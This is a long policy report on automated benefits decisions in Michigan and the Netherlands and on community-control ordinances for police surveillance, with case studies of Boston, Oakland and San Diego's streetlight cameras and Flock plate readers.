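Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software accuse people of fraud as well as calculate what they owed. Before automation, staff decided whether someone had committed fraud. A consulting firm, CSG, criticized them for being reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh, but it still recommended that the new software only propose a decision for an examiner to review. The agency automated the decision instead, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

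The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, opened to claimants in October 2013. When it detected a conflict between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, MiDAS classified the case as fraud. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also indicated that any mistake was unintentional. MiDAS could not assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from error.

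The software usually made its findings at night. It then billed claimants for the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could later intercept their tax refunds. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty. Cahoo had left the benefits system nearly two years earlier and admitted ignoring its messages, as many former claimants might.

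MiDAS also had Robodebt's flaw on a smaller scale. It could spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks, so that someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits for seven seemed to have done both at once. The agency calculated that one claimant, Khadija Cole, had earned exactly $733.45 in every week of a three-month period. When the agency rechecked cases in which staff had been involved, averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of an early batch of reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

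The full recheck covered findings against 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or seven in ten. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. They had still faced a fraud penalty much larger than the overpayment.

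Some sources report higher error rates. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives 93 per cent, from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8 per cent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal, which implies an error rate of 92 per cent among appealed cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure probably overstates the error rate among those who did not.

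The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that the human check did some good, though the agency may have referred different kinds of cases. Nearly half of those findings were still wrong. Automation bias may explain part of this, but a simpler cause is that, according to the court, staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the software. Staff who had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud could not use their own judgment.

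Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules, but his advice "went unheeded". FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. In August the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, turned off the automatic fraud decisions after staff said that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. She still disputed the US Labor Department's view that federal rules did not allow an automated system to make such findings.

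MiDAS made fraud findings on its own for 22 months, but compensation took much longer. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. A court did not give final approval to a separate $20 million settlement until January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

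### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. Parents must pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years, the administration could reclaim the entire year's benefit if parents could not prove they had paid their full share. A family that had received €10,000 and could not document a €500 payment might owe €10,000.

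Of the three cases, only this one involved machine learning. From 2013 the administration used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should examine. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the administration had unlawfully included in the model whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the applications with high scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff were not told why the model had given an application a high score. The human check formally remained, but reviewers lacked the information they needed to question the model's selections.

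The model influenced which families came under suspicion. The repayment rule determined how much they had to repay, and it would have ruined a family just as surely if an official had picked its file at random. Staff also took shortcuts without a model. In 2014, the administration stopped payments to about 300 families because they used the same childcare agency.

An internal legal adviser wrote in 2017 that the administration had wronged those families and should compensate them, and the national ombudsman criticized their treatment the same year. Managers did not act on the adviser's memo. The law also supported the managers' position, since the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019. Journalists, a lawyer for the parents and two members of parliament kept pressing the issue. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the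 state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the administration. The government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation of at least €30,000 each.

### How far the police record carries over

The clearest parallel between the police and benefits cases is the weakening of the human check. In St. Louis, detectives stopped looking for evidence once they had a match, against their own department's policy. In Australia and Michigan, the benefits agencies designed their systems to skip this step. The same data comparison that had once flagged a file for an agency officer now produced a debt, and the change required no new kind of data.

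The ways police acquire technology are a weaker guide to how benefits agencies do. Australia's government announced its debt system in a national budget rather than acquiring it through a free trial. The proposal reached people with the power to refuse it, but it left out the most important part. This is closer to councils approving money for cell-site simulators they could barely identify than to an upgrade nobody voted on. In Michigan, contractors built what the agency asked for, and the agency controlled the fraud rules.

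A review trigger that applied only to AI would have missed both systems. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the contractors tried to use that fact in their defence. The judge replied that the claimants were complaining about rigid rules, whatever the software was called.

The largest difference is that benefits agencies notify people of decisions by letter. Someone who receives a demand for A$6,435 can appeal it, whereas a driver usually does not know that an officer has searched their plate. Robodebt became a national controversy within about three months of its full launch, but officers in the San Diego area had used facial recognition for about two years before the public heard of it.

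Notifying people by letter protects them less than it seems to. Many people in Michigan learned they had been accused of fraud only after the 30-day appeal period had passed, some when the state took their tax refund. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7 per cent of the total. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit nevertheless held that two supervisors were immune from the remaining claimants' lawsuit, partly because the agency had sent notices and offered a hearing before taking any money.

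Benefits files also let agencies correct mistakes in bulk. Each file contains a name, a sum and a reason, so Michigan could reopen 62,784 cases and Australia could refund people who had never complained. Few police departments keep comparable records of their facial recognition searches, so Michigan's 85 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often police systems are wrong. Refunds also can't make up for harms such as 16 months in jail. Even with benefits records, correction can be slow. Robodebt continued for almost three years after its errors became front-page news, although hundreds of thousands of people had letters proving they were affected. Police errors are likely to take longer to correct when the people affected have no such letter.

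## Community-control ordinances: the procedure and its results

A community-control ordinance is a local law that requires public notice and elected officials' approval before police or other city agencies acquire or use surveillance technology. These laws are often called CCOPS, for "community control over police surveillance". The technology itself triggers the review, whatever its price. Under such a law, elected officials would have to vote on the equipment and its use, as well as the money, for both Seattle's grant-funded drone and the plate readers donated to the Los Angeles police.

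Seattle passed the first of these laws after its drone controversy, and in 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a model for other cities. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) counted 14 in September 2020. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), from the New York advocacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), counted 15 because it also included BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's transit system. Boston and San Diego have since passed ordinances, and Quincy, Massachusetts, did so on November 9, 2026 (Boston 25 News, *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 18. The total includes New York City, whose POST Act makes police disclose their tools but does not let the council reject them.

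### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a police department wants to buy forty license plate readers. It starts by giving public notice and publishing an impact report and a draft use policy. The impact report explains how the readers work, what police will do with them and how they may affect residents. At BART, the public must be able to see both documents before the board discusses the technology.

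In some cities an advisory board examines the documents next. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission can question officers in public, ask for a rewrite and recommend that the council approve or reject the proposal. Boston's five-member board instead advises the mayor on surveillance in general.

The council then votes to approve the readers, refuse them or attach conditions. When Oakland's commission recommends approval, it also finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are safe.

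After approval, the department reports every year on how it used the readers. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, reports on data sharing, complaints, policy violations and any disproportionate effect on particular communities. The council can use this information to change the rules. An annual report could also show the total effect of many small upgrades if it compared the system's current reach with what the council first approved.

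Enforcement comes last. If police ignore the procedure, the council can withhold money or order them to stop, and in some cities a resident can sue.

### Clauses that decide what gets reviewed

A broad definition of surveillance technology covers more tools but also creates more paperwork. *Boston's Use of Surveillance Technology*, published by the city, lists 19 policies, on subjects as varied as cell-site simulators, the police fingerprint unit and audio devices that do not record. One policy covers "software and databases", a category so wide that a department could mistake a new program for something it already has permission to use. New Orleans took a narrower approach in 2020. Its council dropped a proposed approval and reporting process for all surveillance technology and instead banned a few named types, including facial recognition and cell-site simulators. The ban does not cover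 other types that police may later want to buy.

Most police tools are older than the ordinance that governs them. Fidler found that all but one of the 14 laws let a council or other body review policies for existing technology as well as new purchases. But these reviews can take years. Cambridge adopted its ordinance in late 2018, and in early 2021 its council was still considering technologies that the city already used.

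Trials and upgrades can be harder to cover because they may not require a new contract. Quincy's ordinance requires a public hearing before the city signs a contract with a new surveillance technology company. If that were the only trigger, an existing supplier could add face recognition to its cameras without a hearing. When Oakland approved police drones, it addressed this problem by allowing the department to buy only models whose capabilities matched the use policy. An officer who wanted a thermal camera that the policy did not mention would first have to request a policy change.

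An exigent-circumstances exemption lets police use a technology in an emergency before the council approves it. Without one, officers might have to wait for a council meeting before using a drone to find a missing child. But the exemption needs a narrow definition of an emergency and a deadline for reporting the use. Oakland police had to submit a report on their emergency drone flights, and in February 2020 the privacy commission asked for amendments because it saw apparent violations of the ordinance.

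Ten of Fidler's 14 laws address equipment from federal programs. Controlling cooperation with federal agents is harder, because a city ordinance binds only the city's own agencies. At the Boston Regional Intelligence Center, city officers share an office with agents from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The council can regulate software that the Boston officers acquire, but it can't require the federal agents to seek approval for their own.

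Private organizations create a similar gap. DeGroff and Cahn compared 13 bans on police facial recognition and found that seven exempted information from third parties. They warned in 2021 that businesses and residents could supply so many matches that police would rely on facial recognition more than before the bans. Two years later, New Orleans police were getting live alerts from Project NOLA, although by then the city had replaced its ban with looser rules.

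Councils also differ on secrecy and lawsuits. Fidler found that only Oakland, Lawrence in Massachusetts and Yellow Springs in Ohio banned nondisclosure agreements with vendors, while Seattle and Berkeley required police to make any such agreements public. DeGroff and Cahn count Seattle's rule as a ban. They found that ten of the 15 places they examined let residents sue over violations, usually only after notifying the city and giving it time to fix the problem. Palo Alto's law rules out such lawsuits. Giving the city time is reasonable when a report is late, since the city can still publish it, but it does less for someone whose movements police have already searched without permission.

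### Boston's foreseeable emergencies

Boston's council passed its ordinance unanimously in 2021. By September 2026, police had acquired and used social media monitoring software without the council's approval for three years in a row, according to Miller's (2026) *Councillor Culpepper raises alarm over new police surveillance tools*.

In its July 2025 annual report, the city disclosed that the department had used three such tools and had cited the 2024 presidential election as an exigent circumstance. In February 2025, three months after the election, police resumed using one of them, Chorus Intelligence Suite, without citing a specific threat. The council voted that July to block the software. But the next annual report showed that police had continued to use Chorus and another monitoring tool, Site Feed, and had begun using a new one, LifeRaft, in June 2026.

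Council members questioned the police commissioner, Michael Cox, at a hearing on November 10, and he repeatedly cited the emergency clause. Police officials gave the presidential election, the city's Caribbean Carnival and the World Cup as examples of exigent circumstances, according to Miller's *Councilors, community activists grill police, city on surveillance technology* (2026). The dates of all three events are known well in advance, so the department could have asked for approval months earlier, even if it had good reasons to prepare for large crowds. A better test for an emergency would be whether police had time to seek a vote.

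Cox told the council that the process worked, because police had explained to it what they used, how and when. The ordinance did produce this information. Council members learned about LifeRaft from the annual report and might not otherwise have known to ask about it. But they were supposed to decide before police used the software, and when they did vote against a tool, police kept using it.

Boston also released the annual reports late, in July 2025 and September 2026, although they are due in May. The city's advisory board lists only four meetings between December 2024 and July 2026, so it was unlikely to make up for the missing oversight.

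The same September report described Boston's 2025 trial of Flock plate readers. Under the city's agreement with Flock, data sharing was supposed to be off, but the city discovered that the company was sharing plate data with outside police agencies, according to TechRadar's *Hackers found Flock cameras can track more than just cars*. Law enforcement across the country could access the data. Boston police ended the trial, then began trials with two other vendors, Motorola and Axon. Council member Ben Weber said the council should review those trials too, since none of its members knew what the companies were doing.

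Weber filed amendments to the ordinance on September 23, 2026, with the support of all but one colleague. According to Miller's *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (2026), the main changes would require police to notify the council within 30 days of deploying a technology under the emergency clause, disclose the number and locations of their plate readers, and stop using a technology if the council disapproved. Fatema Ahmad, who leads the Muslim Justice League, called it embarrassing that the last requirement had to be written into law.

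Under the 30-day deadline, police would have had to tell the council about LifeRaft by the end of July at the latest, about six weeks before the annual report appeared. The council could then have objected soon after the World Cup, while the software was still new to officers. But the deadline would not have prevented the first use, and a department that ignored a vote in 2025 might also ignore a deadline.

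The council's control over money gives it a stronger means of enforcement. At the November hearings, police sought approval for a $13 million federal grant for surveillance technology and emergency management in Boston and neighboring communities. The council could refuse the grant, or withhold approval until police stopped using the software it had rejected. Refusal would be a blunt way to enforce a rule about three or four computer programs, because it would also cost the region money for emergency response.

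### Oakland's commission and the vote it lost

Oakland has one of the most complete ordinances. In DeGroff and Cahn's comparison, only Oakland, Lawrence and Seattle have all five features they looked for: council approval, annual reports, use policies, a ban on nondisclosure agreements and a right to sue. When Oakland's law passed, the ACLU of Northern California said it required both the Privacy Advisory Commission and the council to review and approve any surveillance technology. The commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council's at-large member and one for the mayor.

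The review of police drones shows what the commission could accomplish. After it questioned the report on emergency flights in February 2020, it sent the proposed drone policy to a special committee because members worried about flights over large crowds. Commissioners debated the policy at three meetings. In December the council approved it, with the restriction on capabilities and a ban on using city funds to buy the drones. At the same meeting the council banned police from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which identifies people by features such as their faces. By then the council had approved seven other technologies, or six if the published total included the drones.

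The commission had much more trouble checking a system that police already used. In May 2021 the council's public safety committee ordered the police to give it reports and audits on their plate readers, including information on which outside agencies had access to the data. By August the police had still not produced all the documents (The Oaklandside, 2021). In September the commission's chair, Brian Hofer, and Secure Justice, a nonprofit he ran that campaigns against surveillance, sued the police department and the city attorney's office. In their *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021), they asked a court to enforce the rules.

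The case ended in a settlement in 2024. A year later Hofer and Secure Justice sued again, alleging that Oakland had broken the settlement, state law and its own policies, and had shared plate data improperly. They asked the court to stop the city from using plate readers, according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025). Enforcement by lawsuit can be slow, as the three years between the first petition and the settlement show.

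While that dispute continued, Oakland police asked for a new two-year contract with Flock. The commission, which had two vacant seats in September 2025, voted 4–2 against the proposal in October, citing privacy concerns, Piedmont Exedra reported. When the proposal reached the public safety committee in November, more than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them opposed. The committee split 2–2. Oakland North (2025) reported that the proposal would therefore not go to the full council.

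The council's rules committee moved the contract forward anyway, and in December the council approved the roughly $2 million deal 7–1. Carroll Fife cast the only vote against it, according to Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025). Rowena Brown, who had joined Fife in opposing the contract in committee, did not vote against it this time.

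Hoodline called the contract a renewal that would maintain the existing network, while Gokhale (2025), in *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, called it an expansion. Both descriptions fit, because the contract kept about 290 plate readers running and also allowed up to 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, as well as connections to private cameras. A council member who wanted to keep the plate readers running therefore had a reason to vote for the new capabilities too.

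The opposition did win conditions. According to the news aggregator Particle News, the council banned sharing data with immigration authorities or for other states' investigations of reproductive or gender-related care. Any new data sharing needs two separate approvals, and an independent auditor must check the system every quarter. The city must also invite competing bids within 18 months. These terms, especially the limits on data sharing, address problems that Mountain View and other cities had discovered. But police had not produced all the audits that Oakland ordered in the past.

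Particle News reported that some commissioners resigned during the dispute. The commission continued its work with new members, and in April 2026 its vice chair moved to recommend another police technology to the council, according to draft minutes (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026). The commission's influence depends on the council's willingness to listen. Requiring a larger council majority to overrule the commission would give it more power, but seven votes out of eight would have met almost any such requirement.

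### Counting approvals and refusals

Seattle's law is the oldest, but its early results are less clear than Oakland's. Fidler reports that by September 2020 the city had approved surveillance technologies under its ordinance and published annual reports. He lists Oakland, Davis and Santa Clara County, but not Seattle, as places that had also required changes to use policies. That omission doesn't prove that Seattle's council accepted every proposal as written, and the city may have negotiated changes before a formal vote.

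The table lists decisions in places where the sources give enough detail to compare them.

| Place | Approved | Refused or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Some technologies by September 2020 | No refusals in Fidler's survey |
| BART | Technologies at two board meetings in 2019; seven in use by mid-2020 | No refusals in DeGroff and Cahn's survey |
| Oakland | Seven technologies by December 2020; the Flock contract in 2025 | Biometric surveillance and predictive policing banned; drones restricted |
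| Boston | 19 published use policies, though not necessarily 19 council votes | Social media software rejected in 2025, but police kept using it |
| Berkeley | One-year extension for plate readers in 2026 | Expansion to a combined Flock platform declined |

Councils approve more proposals than they refuse, but this alone does not mean that their reviews are careless. A department that expects hard questions may drop a weak proposal before the vote, or narrow it until the council will accept it. Police in a city without an ordinance might have bought the same tool in its original form. But officers may also avoid a review by using someone else's system, which leaves the council with no proposal to consider. Counting proposals that departments withdrew or rewrote would make the approval rate more useful.

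The Oakland bans also differ from refusals because a ban can cover a technology that police have not asked to buy. Banning a technology early is easier because no officers depend on it yet and the city has no contract to cancel. Cambridge, by contrast, canceled a Flock deal in December 2025 after police argued that losing the technology would be a setback (Cambridge Day, 2025).

### From disclosure to changed behavior

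The best-supported benefit of these laws is disclosure. Cambridge's second annual report, published in February 2020, was 62 pages long and covered more than 40 technologies in 23 city departments. The police alone used 26. Council members then asked for figures on ShotSpotter, the gunshot-detection system, including how many shots reported by residents the system had missed. They might not have known enough to ask this without the report. DeGroff and Cahn caution that other cities give vague or standardized answers, or make their documents hard to find.

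Ordinances have also changed written policies. Oakland's drone rules are the clearest example, and Fidler also found required revisions in Davis and Santa Clara County. A few councils have rejected technologies, as Berkeley's did with Flock's combined platform. These decisions are easy to verify because they leave a public record.

Changes in what officers do are much harder to establish. Berkeley's police chief issued an order in 2020 telling officers that the city's ordinance prohibited Clearview, the facial recognition service. This is evidence that the law influenced the department's internal instructions, but not that officers obeyed them. In Boston, by contrast, police continued to use software after the council had rejected it. To measure behavior, an auditor would have to compare officers' searches before and after a new policy, including searches by partner agencies on their behalf.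 Neither Fidler nor DeGroff and Cahn tried to do this, since many of the laws were too new.

Fidler's overall assessment was nevertheless favorable. Seven of the 14 places were actively using their ordinances, four were inactive, two had laws too recent to judge, and Fidler could not verify what had happened in Nashville. Among the 12 places with older laws, 58 per cent were actively using them. The inactive cities were mostly small, and Fidler suggests that their police may have had no new technology to review.

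"Active" is a modest standard, however. Only four of the seven active places had approved any technologies or policies, and the other three, Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco, had so far produced only reports. Fidler's survey can show that cities were following the procedure, which was useful to know in 2020, but not that residents were under less surveillance.

Fidler's stronger argument is that councils can regulate police technology earlier and more specifically than courts can. Federal courts took more than ten years to start ruling consistently that police need a warrant for cell-site simulators, and the devices were widespread by then. A council can act before police use a device. It can also prohibit particular uses, such as tracking shoplifters with equipment bought for terrorism investigations, whereas under current constitutional law courts cannot limit a technology to certain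 kinds of crime.

### Using the laws to resist surveillance

DeGroff and Cahn were optimistic too, but they pointed out that disclosure alone doesn't remove an invasive tool. Residents and campaign groups have to keep reading the documents, attending the meetings and pressing the council to act. A police department has paid staff to make its case, while most of its critics are volunteers.

Some opponents of surveillance worry that taking part in the process makes it look legitimate. If a council approves a plate reader after three public meetings, police can defend it as the community's choice. In the 2023 law review article *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, law professor Vincent Southerland argues that people who want to abolish police surveillance should use oversight laws anyway. The laws can reveal what surveillance technology police have and give opponents a formal occasion to organize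 against it.

Oakland's experience supports both sides. Its process gave campaigners an official forum, where they helped win restrictions on drones, and the council banned two technologies. Five years later, campaigners persuaded the commission and half of the public safety committee to reject Flock, but lost decisively in the full council. Police can now point to an approval that followed months of debate. But without the ordinance, opponents would probably have had fewer hearings and less information, and the contract might have passed without its new limits on data sharing.

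### The cost and speed of review

Police and mayors object that the ordinances take too much time and money. *Four Obstacles to Local Surveillance Ordinances* (Fidler and Liu, 2020) examines five cities where proposals had stalled: St. Louis, Hartford, Ann Arbor, Miami Beach and Northampton. The mayor's office in St. Louis and the police in Miami Beach warned that the ordinances would be expensive and take "thousands of man hours". Police in Ann Arbor and Hartford feared that the rules would make it harder to fight crime. In Miami Beach, the proposal never returned to the council's agenda after police submitted a memorandum against it in July 2017.

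Departments have to write impact reports and policies, search their records every year and send officers to public meetings. This takes time, but 2,000 hours is roughly one employee's working year, enough for a city with 40 technologies to spend 50 hours on each. Whether this is expensive depends on the size of the city and on what the review prevents. In Mountain View, carefully checking the settings at the start could have cost far less than the plate-reader contract that the city later ended.

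Delay is a more serious concern. At least ten months passed between the Oakland commission's questions about drones in February 2020 and the council's approval in December. During that time, officers may have had to work without drones they could have used safely, except in emergencies. The review also gave the city better rules, and it is hard to say how much faster the process could have gone without losing those improvements.

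Councils could spend less time on low-risk equipment. Boston's list includes audio devices that don't record alongside cell-site simulators and the gang database. A city could approve the simpler devices as a group and reserve full hearings for tools that identify people, track them or combine records about them. If an upgrade gave a device one of those abilities, the city would need to send it back for a full hearing. Otherwise a camera approved as low-risk equipment could start recognizing faces without another vote.

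## San Diego from 2016 to 2026: streetlights, an ordinance and a cancelled contract

San Diego has installed and then shut down two networks of streetlight cameras in ten years. The first went up without any review of its use for surveillance. The backlash led to a community-control ordinance, and the second network had to go through the review it required.

### Streetlights with cameras inside

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with built-in sensors. The city's Sustainability Department proposed them to save energy and tell residents about traffic and available parking. The city council treated the project as an infrastructure purchase. Nobody asked council members to consider police use, because police had no part in the plan. The members took well over a year to realize that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a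 one-off* (2026). PANA, a group that works with immigrants and refugees and campaigned against the cameras, reposted the article from the San Diego Union-Tribune.

In 2018 police began using the footage to solve crimes, notably a deadly shooting at a fried-chicken restaurant. The department made this decision alone. No purchasing rule applied because it wasn't buying anything, and San Diego had no law on new uses of existing equipment. Video from the cameras also later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

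Once residents learned that police were using the cameras, they wanted to know who else had access. Civil rights groups and technology experts formed a coalition against the network, and in late summer 2020 the mayor, Kevin Faulconer, had it turned off. But in June 2022 a grand jury found no valid privacy concerns in police use of the streetlights and urged the city to restore it immediately. Todd Gloria, the next mayor, cited that finding in *From the Mayor's Desk* (2023) to argue for new cameras.

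### A backlog of 300 technologies

In August 2022 the council adopted the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance. As is usual under such laws, a Privacy Advisory Board reviews each impact report and use policy before the council votes.

The ordinance also covered equipment the city already had, and departments had one year to get it approved. Staff listed about 300 existing technologies. None had completed the review by mid-2023, so the council extended the grace period to four years that August, according to the San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024). The table compares the pace each deadline required with the pace the city achieved. It counts the grace period from September 2022, the cut-off date for "existing" technology.

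| | Technologies | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the one-year deadline | 300 | 12 | 25 |
| Required by the four-year deadline | 300 | 48 | 6.3 |
| Required from August 2023, with none finished | 300 | 37 | 8.1 |
| Achieved in the first two reviews, to November 2023 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Achieved for police technologies, August 2023 to December 2025 | 54 | 28 | 1.9 |

The last figure is a minimum for the whole city, since other departments may also have received approvals. At 1.9 reviews a month, the city would have finished about 71 by September 2026, less than a quarter of the original list.

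The council could hardly have refused the extension, because departments would then have lost their authority to use everything on the list. But it could have kept the one-year deadline for the thirty most intrusive tools and given only the rest more time, instead of extending the deadline for all the old equipment. Reviewing thirty tools in a year would have meant 2.5 reviews a month, not far above the rate the police later managed.

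### Approval against the board's advice

Police wanted new cameras on 500 streetlights, this time with license plate readers, and these were the first technologies to complete the process. In June 2023 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board unanimously recommended that the council reject both. The board objected to a lack of transparency, missing information about vendors and weak safeguards against unauthorized access, according to its *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024).

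The council approved the cameras and readers anyway on August 1. In the San Diego Police Department's *SDPD receives City Council approval to use smart streetlight* (2023), Gloria said that the earlier streetlights had helped police catch suspects in deadly crimes. The contract still needed approval. In November the board unanimously raised two more concerns: nothing prohibited the vendors from sharing data, and the city would lose access to its data when the contract ended.

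On November 14 the council approved a five-year agreement with the camera supplier Ubicquia, which paired its cameras with Flock's plate readers, according to 10News' *San Diego Mayor Gloria signs use of Smart Streetlights*. The San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023) described the decision as the end of nearly eight months of discussion. Unlike the council of 2016, this one knew it was approving police surveillance and had written objections from its own advisers.

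The unauthorized access the board had warned about occurred within seven weeks of the contract vote. Tamrat reported in the San Diego newspaper Voice & Viewpoint that outside agencies accessed the city's plate data nearly 13,000 times between December 29, 2023, and January 17, 2024, or about 650 times a day. San Diego police ended the access in under three weeks, while Mountain View's police took almost seventeen months to find a similar problem.

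Accounts differ on which agencies searched the data. In a statement quoted by KPBS (2025), Gloria blamed a configuration error for letting California agencies search it, and said the city does not share it with federal immigration agencies. But Border Patrol and ICE also searched it, according to *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), The Dispute Index's digest of news reports.

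### What the 2024 amendments exempted

In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 to narrow the ordinance. According to Axios (2024), the majority argued that the ordinance forced staff to review uncontroversial technologies such as key-card access to city buildings, which affected only employees. The complaint was reasonable given the backlog. The amended law exempts badge readers and devices that officers use only for parking tickets.

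Other exemptions cover much more police work. City employees on federal task forces do not have to follow the ordinance when doing task-force work. Police may use databases that other government agencies control, including those of the regional body that had introduced facial recognition without a council vote. They may also use software to analyze data from any surveillance technology that the council has approved or exempted.

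The last exemption covers the kind of change that can turn separate devices into a platform. In December 2025 police signed a contract for Flock Nova, which lets officers search several sources of police data together. They said it was exempt from the public review and did not take it through the process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The council voted on the department's plate readers that month, but not on this software.

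The amended ordinance requires the annual report to list, for each approved technology, the software updates, hardware upgrades and configuration changes that expanded or reduced its capabilities. A council could use this list to track how small upgrades add up, but the list arrives after the changes, and exempt software doesn't need an annual report.

### Emergency cameras for Pride and Comic-Con

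In July 2024 police used the ordinance's exigent-circumstances exemption to put streetlight cameras at 14 locations in the Hillcrest neighborhood before the Pride festival and at nine downtown before Comic-Con. The police department decided that the exemption applied. Under the ordinance, city staff acting in good faith may declare an emergency if a danger of death or serious injury requires the technology. The ordinance requires the danger to be "imminent" only when the threat is to property.

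Both events take place every July, so police knew the dates long in advance, as with Boston's election and World Cup. They could still have received a late warning of a specific threat. The advisory board would have struggled to review an ordinary request quickly, because it did not meet between May and September 19.

### The annual report and the value of the cameras

In 2025 the council added a condition to its budget that police could keep the plate readers only if their annual report was approved. *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*, published by the city on Inside San Diego, listed three meetings to review the report, starting with the advisory board's on November 5.

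In its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to stop using the readers until police corrected the report, and found that both Flock and the department were violating the ordinance. But it praised the department's cooperation and noted that the city had no professional privacy staff to help with the work.

Several of the board's criticisms concerned the city's ability to supervise Flock. The company's contract was only an addendum to the streetlight agreement with Ubicquia. Flock had given the city an outside audit of its security controls, but the audit did not cover privacy, and apparently nobody at the city was reviewing such audits. Police could see a log of activity in their own part of Flock's cloud system, but had no practical way to check independently whether anyone had accessed the data from another part. The board therefore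 wanted Flock to state in writing every year that no undisclosed access had occurred. The city would still be relying on Flock's word, but could hold the company responsible if the statement proved false.

The board also wanted better evidence that the readers worked. Police said the readers had aided 600 investigations, led to more than 420 arrests and helped solve four homicides, according to Particle.news' *San Diego Panel Advances License-Plate Readers in Citywide Surveillance Reauthorization*. They also credited the readers with recovering at least 20 firearms and $5.8 million in stolen property linked to 440 stolen vehicles. The city said officers made fewer unnecessary stops because the system alerted them only to vehicles linked to a crime. According to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025), police told the council that this help mattered more because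 the department was short of staff.

Like Denver's figures, these totals do not show what police would have achieved without the readers. According to the annual report, the readers had assisted in 11 homicide cases, and the board asked how many homicides the city has in a year. It also asked whether older records could show if police now closed more cases than before. The board conceded that the effect on crime was hard to measure and that little historical data existed.

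A week after the board's memo, the council's public safety committee voted 4–0 to reauthorize all 54 police technologies (Bremer, 2025, *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police*). On December 9, after nearly six hours of testimony and debate, the full council voted 5–3 to keep the license plate readers (Times of San Diego, 2025, *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition*). By then members knew about the 13,000 outside searches and had the board's finding that police were breaking the ordinance.

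### From renewal to shutdown in five months

In June 2026 a majority of the council again supported the readers by voting to continue the Flock contract, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS story. In September the local ACLU foundation sued the city and its police over the cameras.

On October 13, council member Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for Flock several times, called for an end to the contract. His reversal gave opponents a majority, as McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*. Eight days later, a council committee voted unanimously to stop using the readers, according to PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026).

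On November 12, McWhinney (2026) revealed in *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* that police had searched for the cars of one of their officers and a member of the public. The searches were part of an official internal affairs investigation, although some coverage suggested that a single officer had misused the cameras. The officer under investigation was accused of starting a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. In August 2025, internal affairs looked up both people's private vehicles in the plate-reader records. According to The Dispute Index, the results gave no sign that the vehicles had been close together. Location data from his patrol car later placed it at her home.

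The department told NBC 7 San Diego that its policy did not limit the readers to criminal investigations and that internal affairs had used them in six misconduct cases. Investigating an officer who may have exploited a victim is a legitimate purpose, but the search also covered the victim, and the city had promoted the readers as a way to solve crimes. The police officers' union demanded that the city stop using Flock for administrative investigations.

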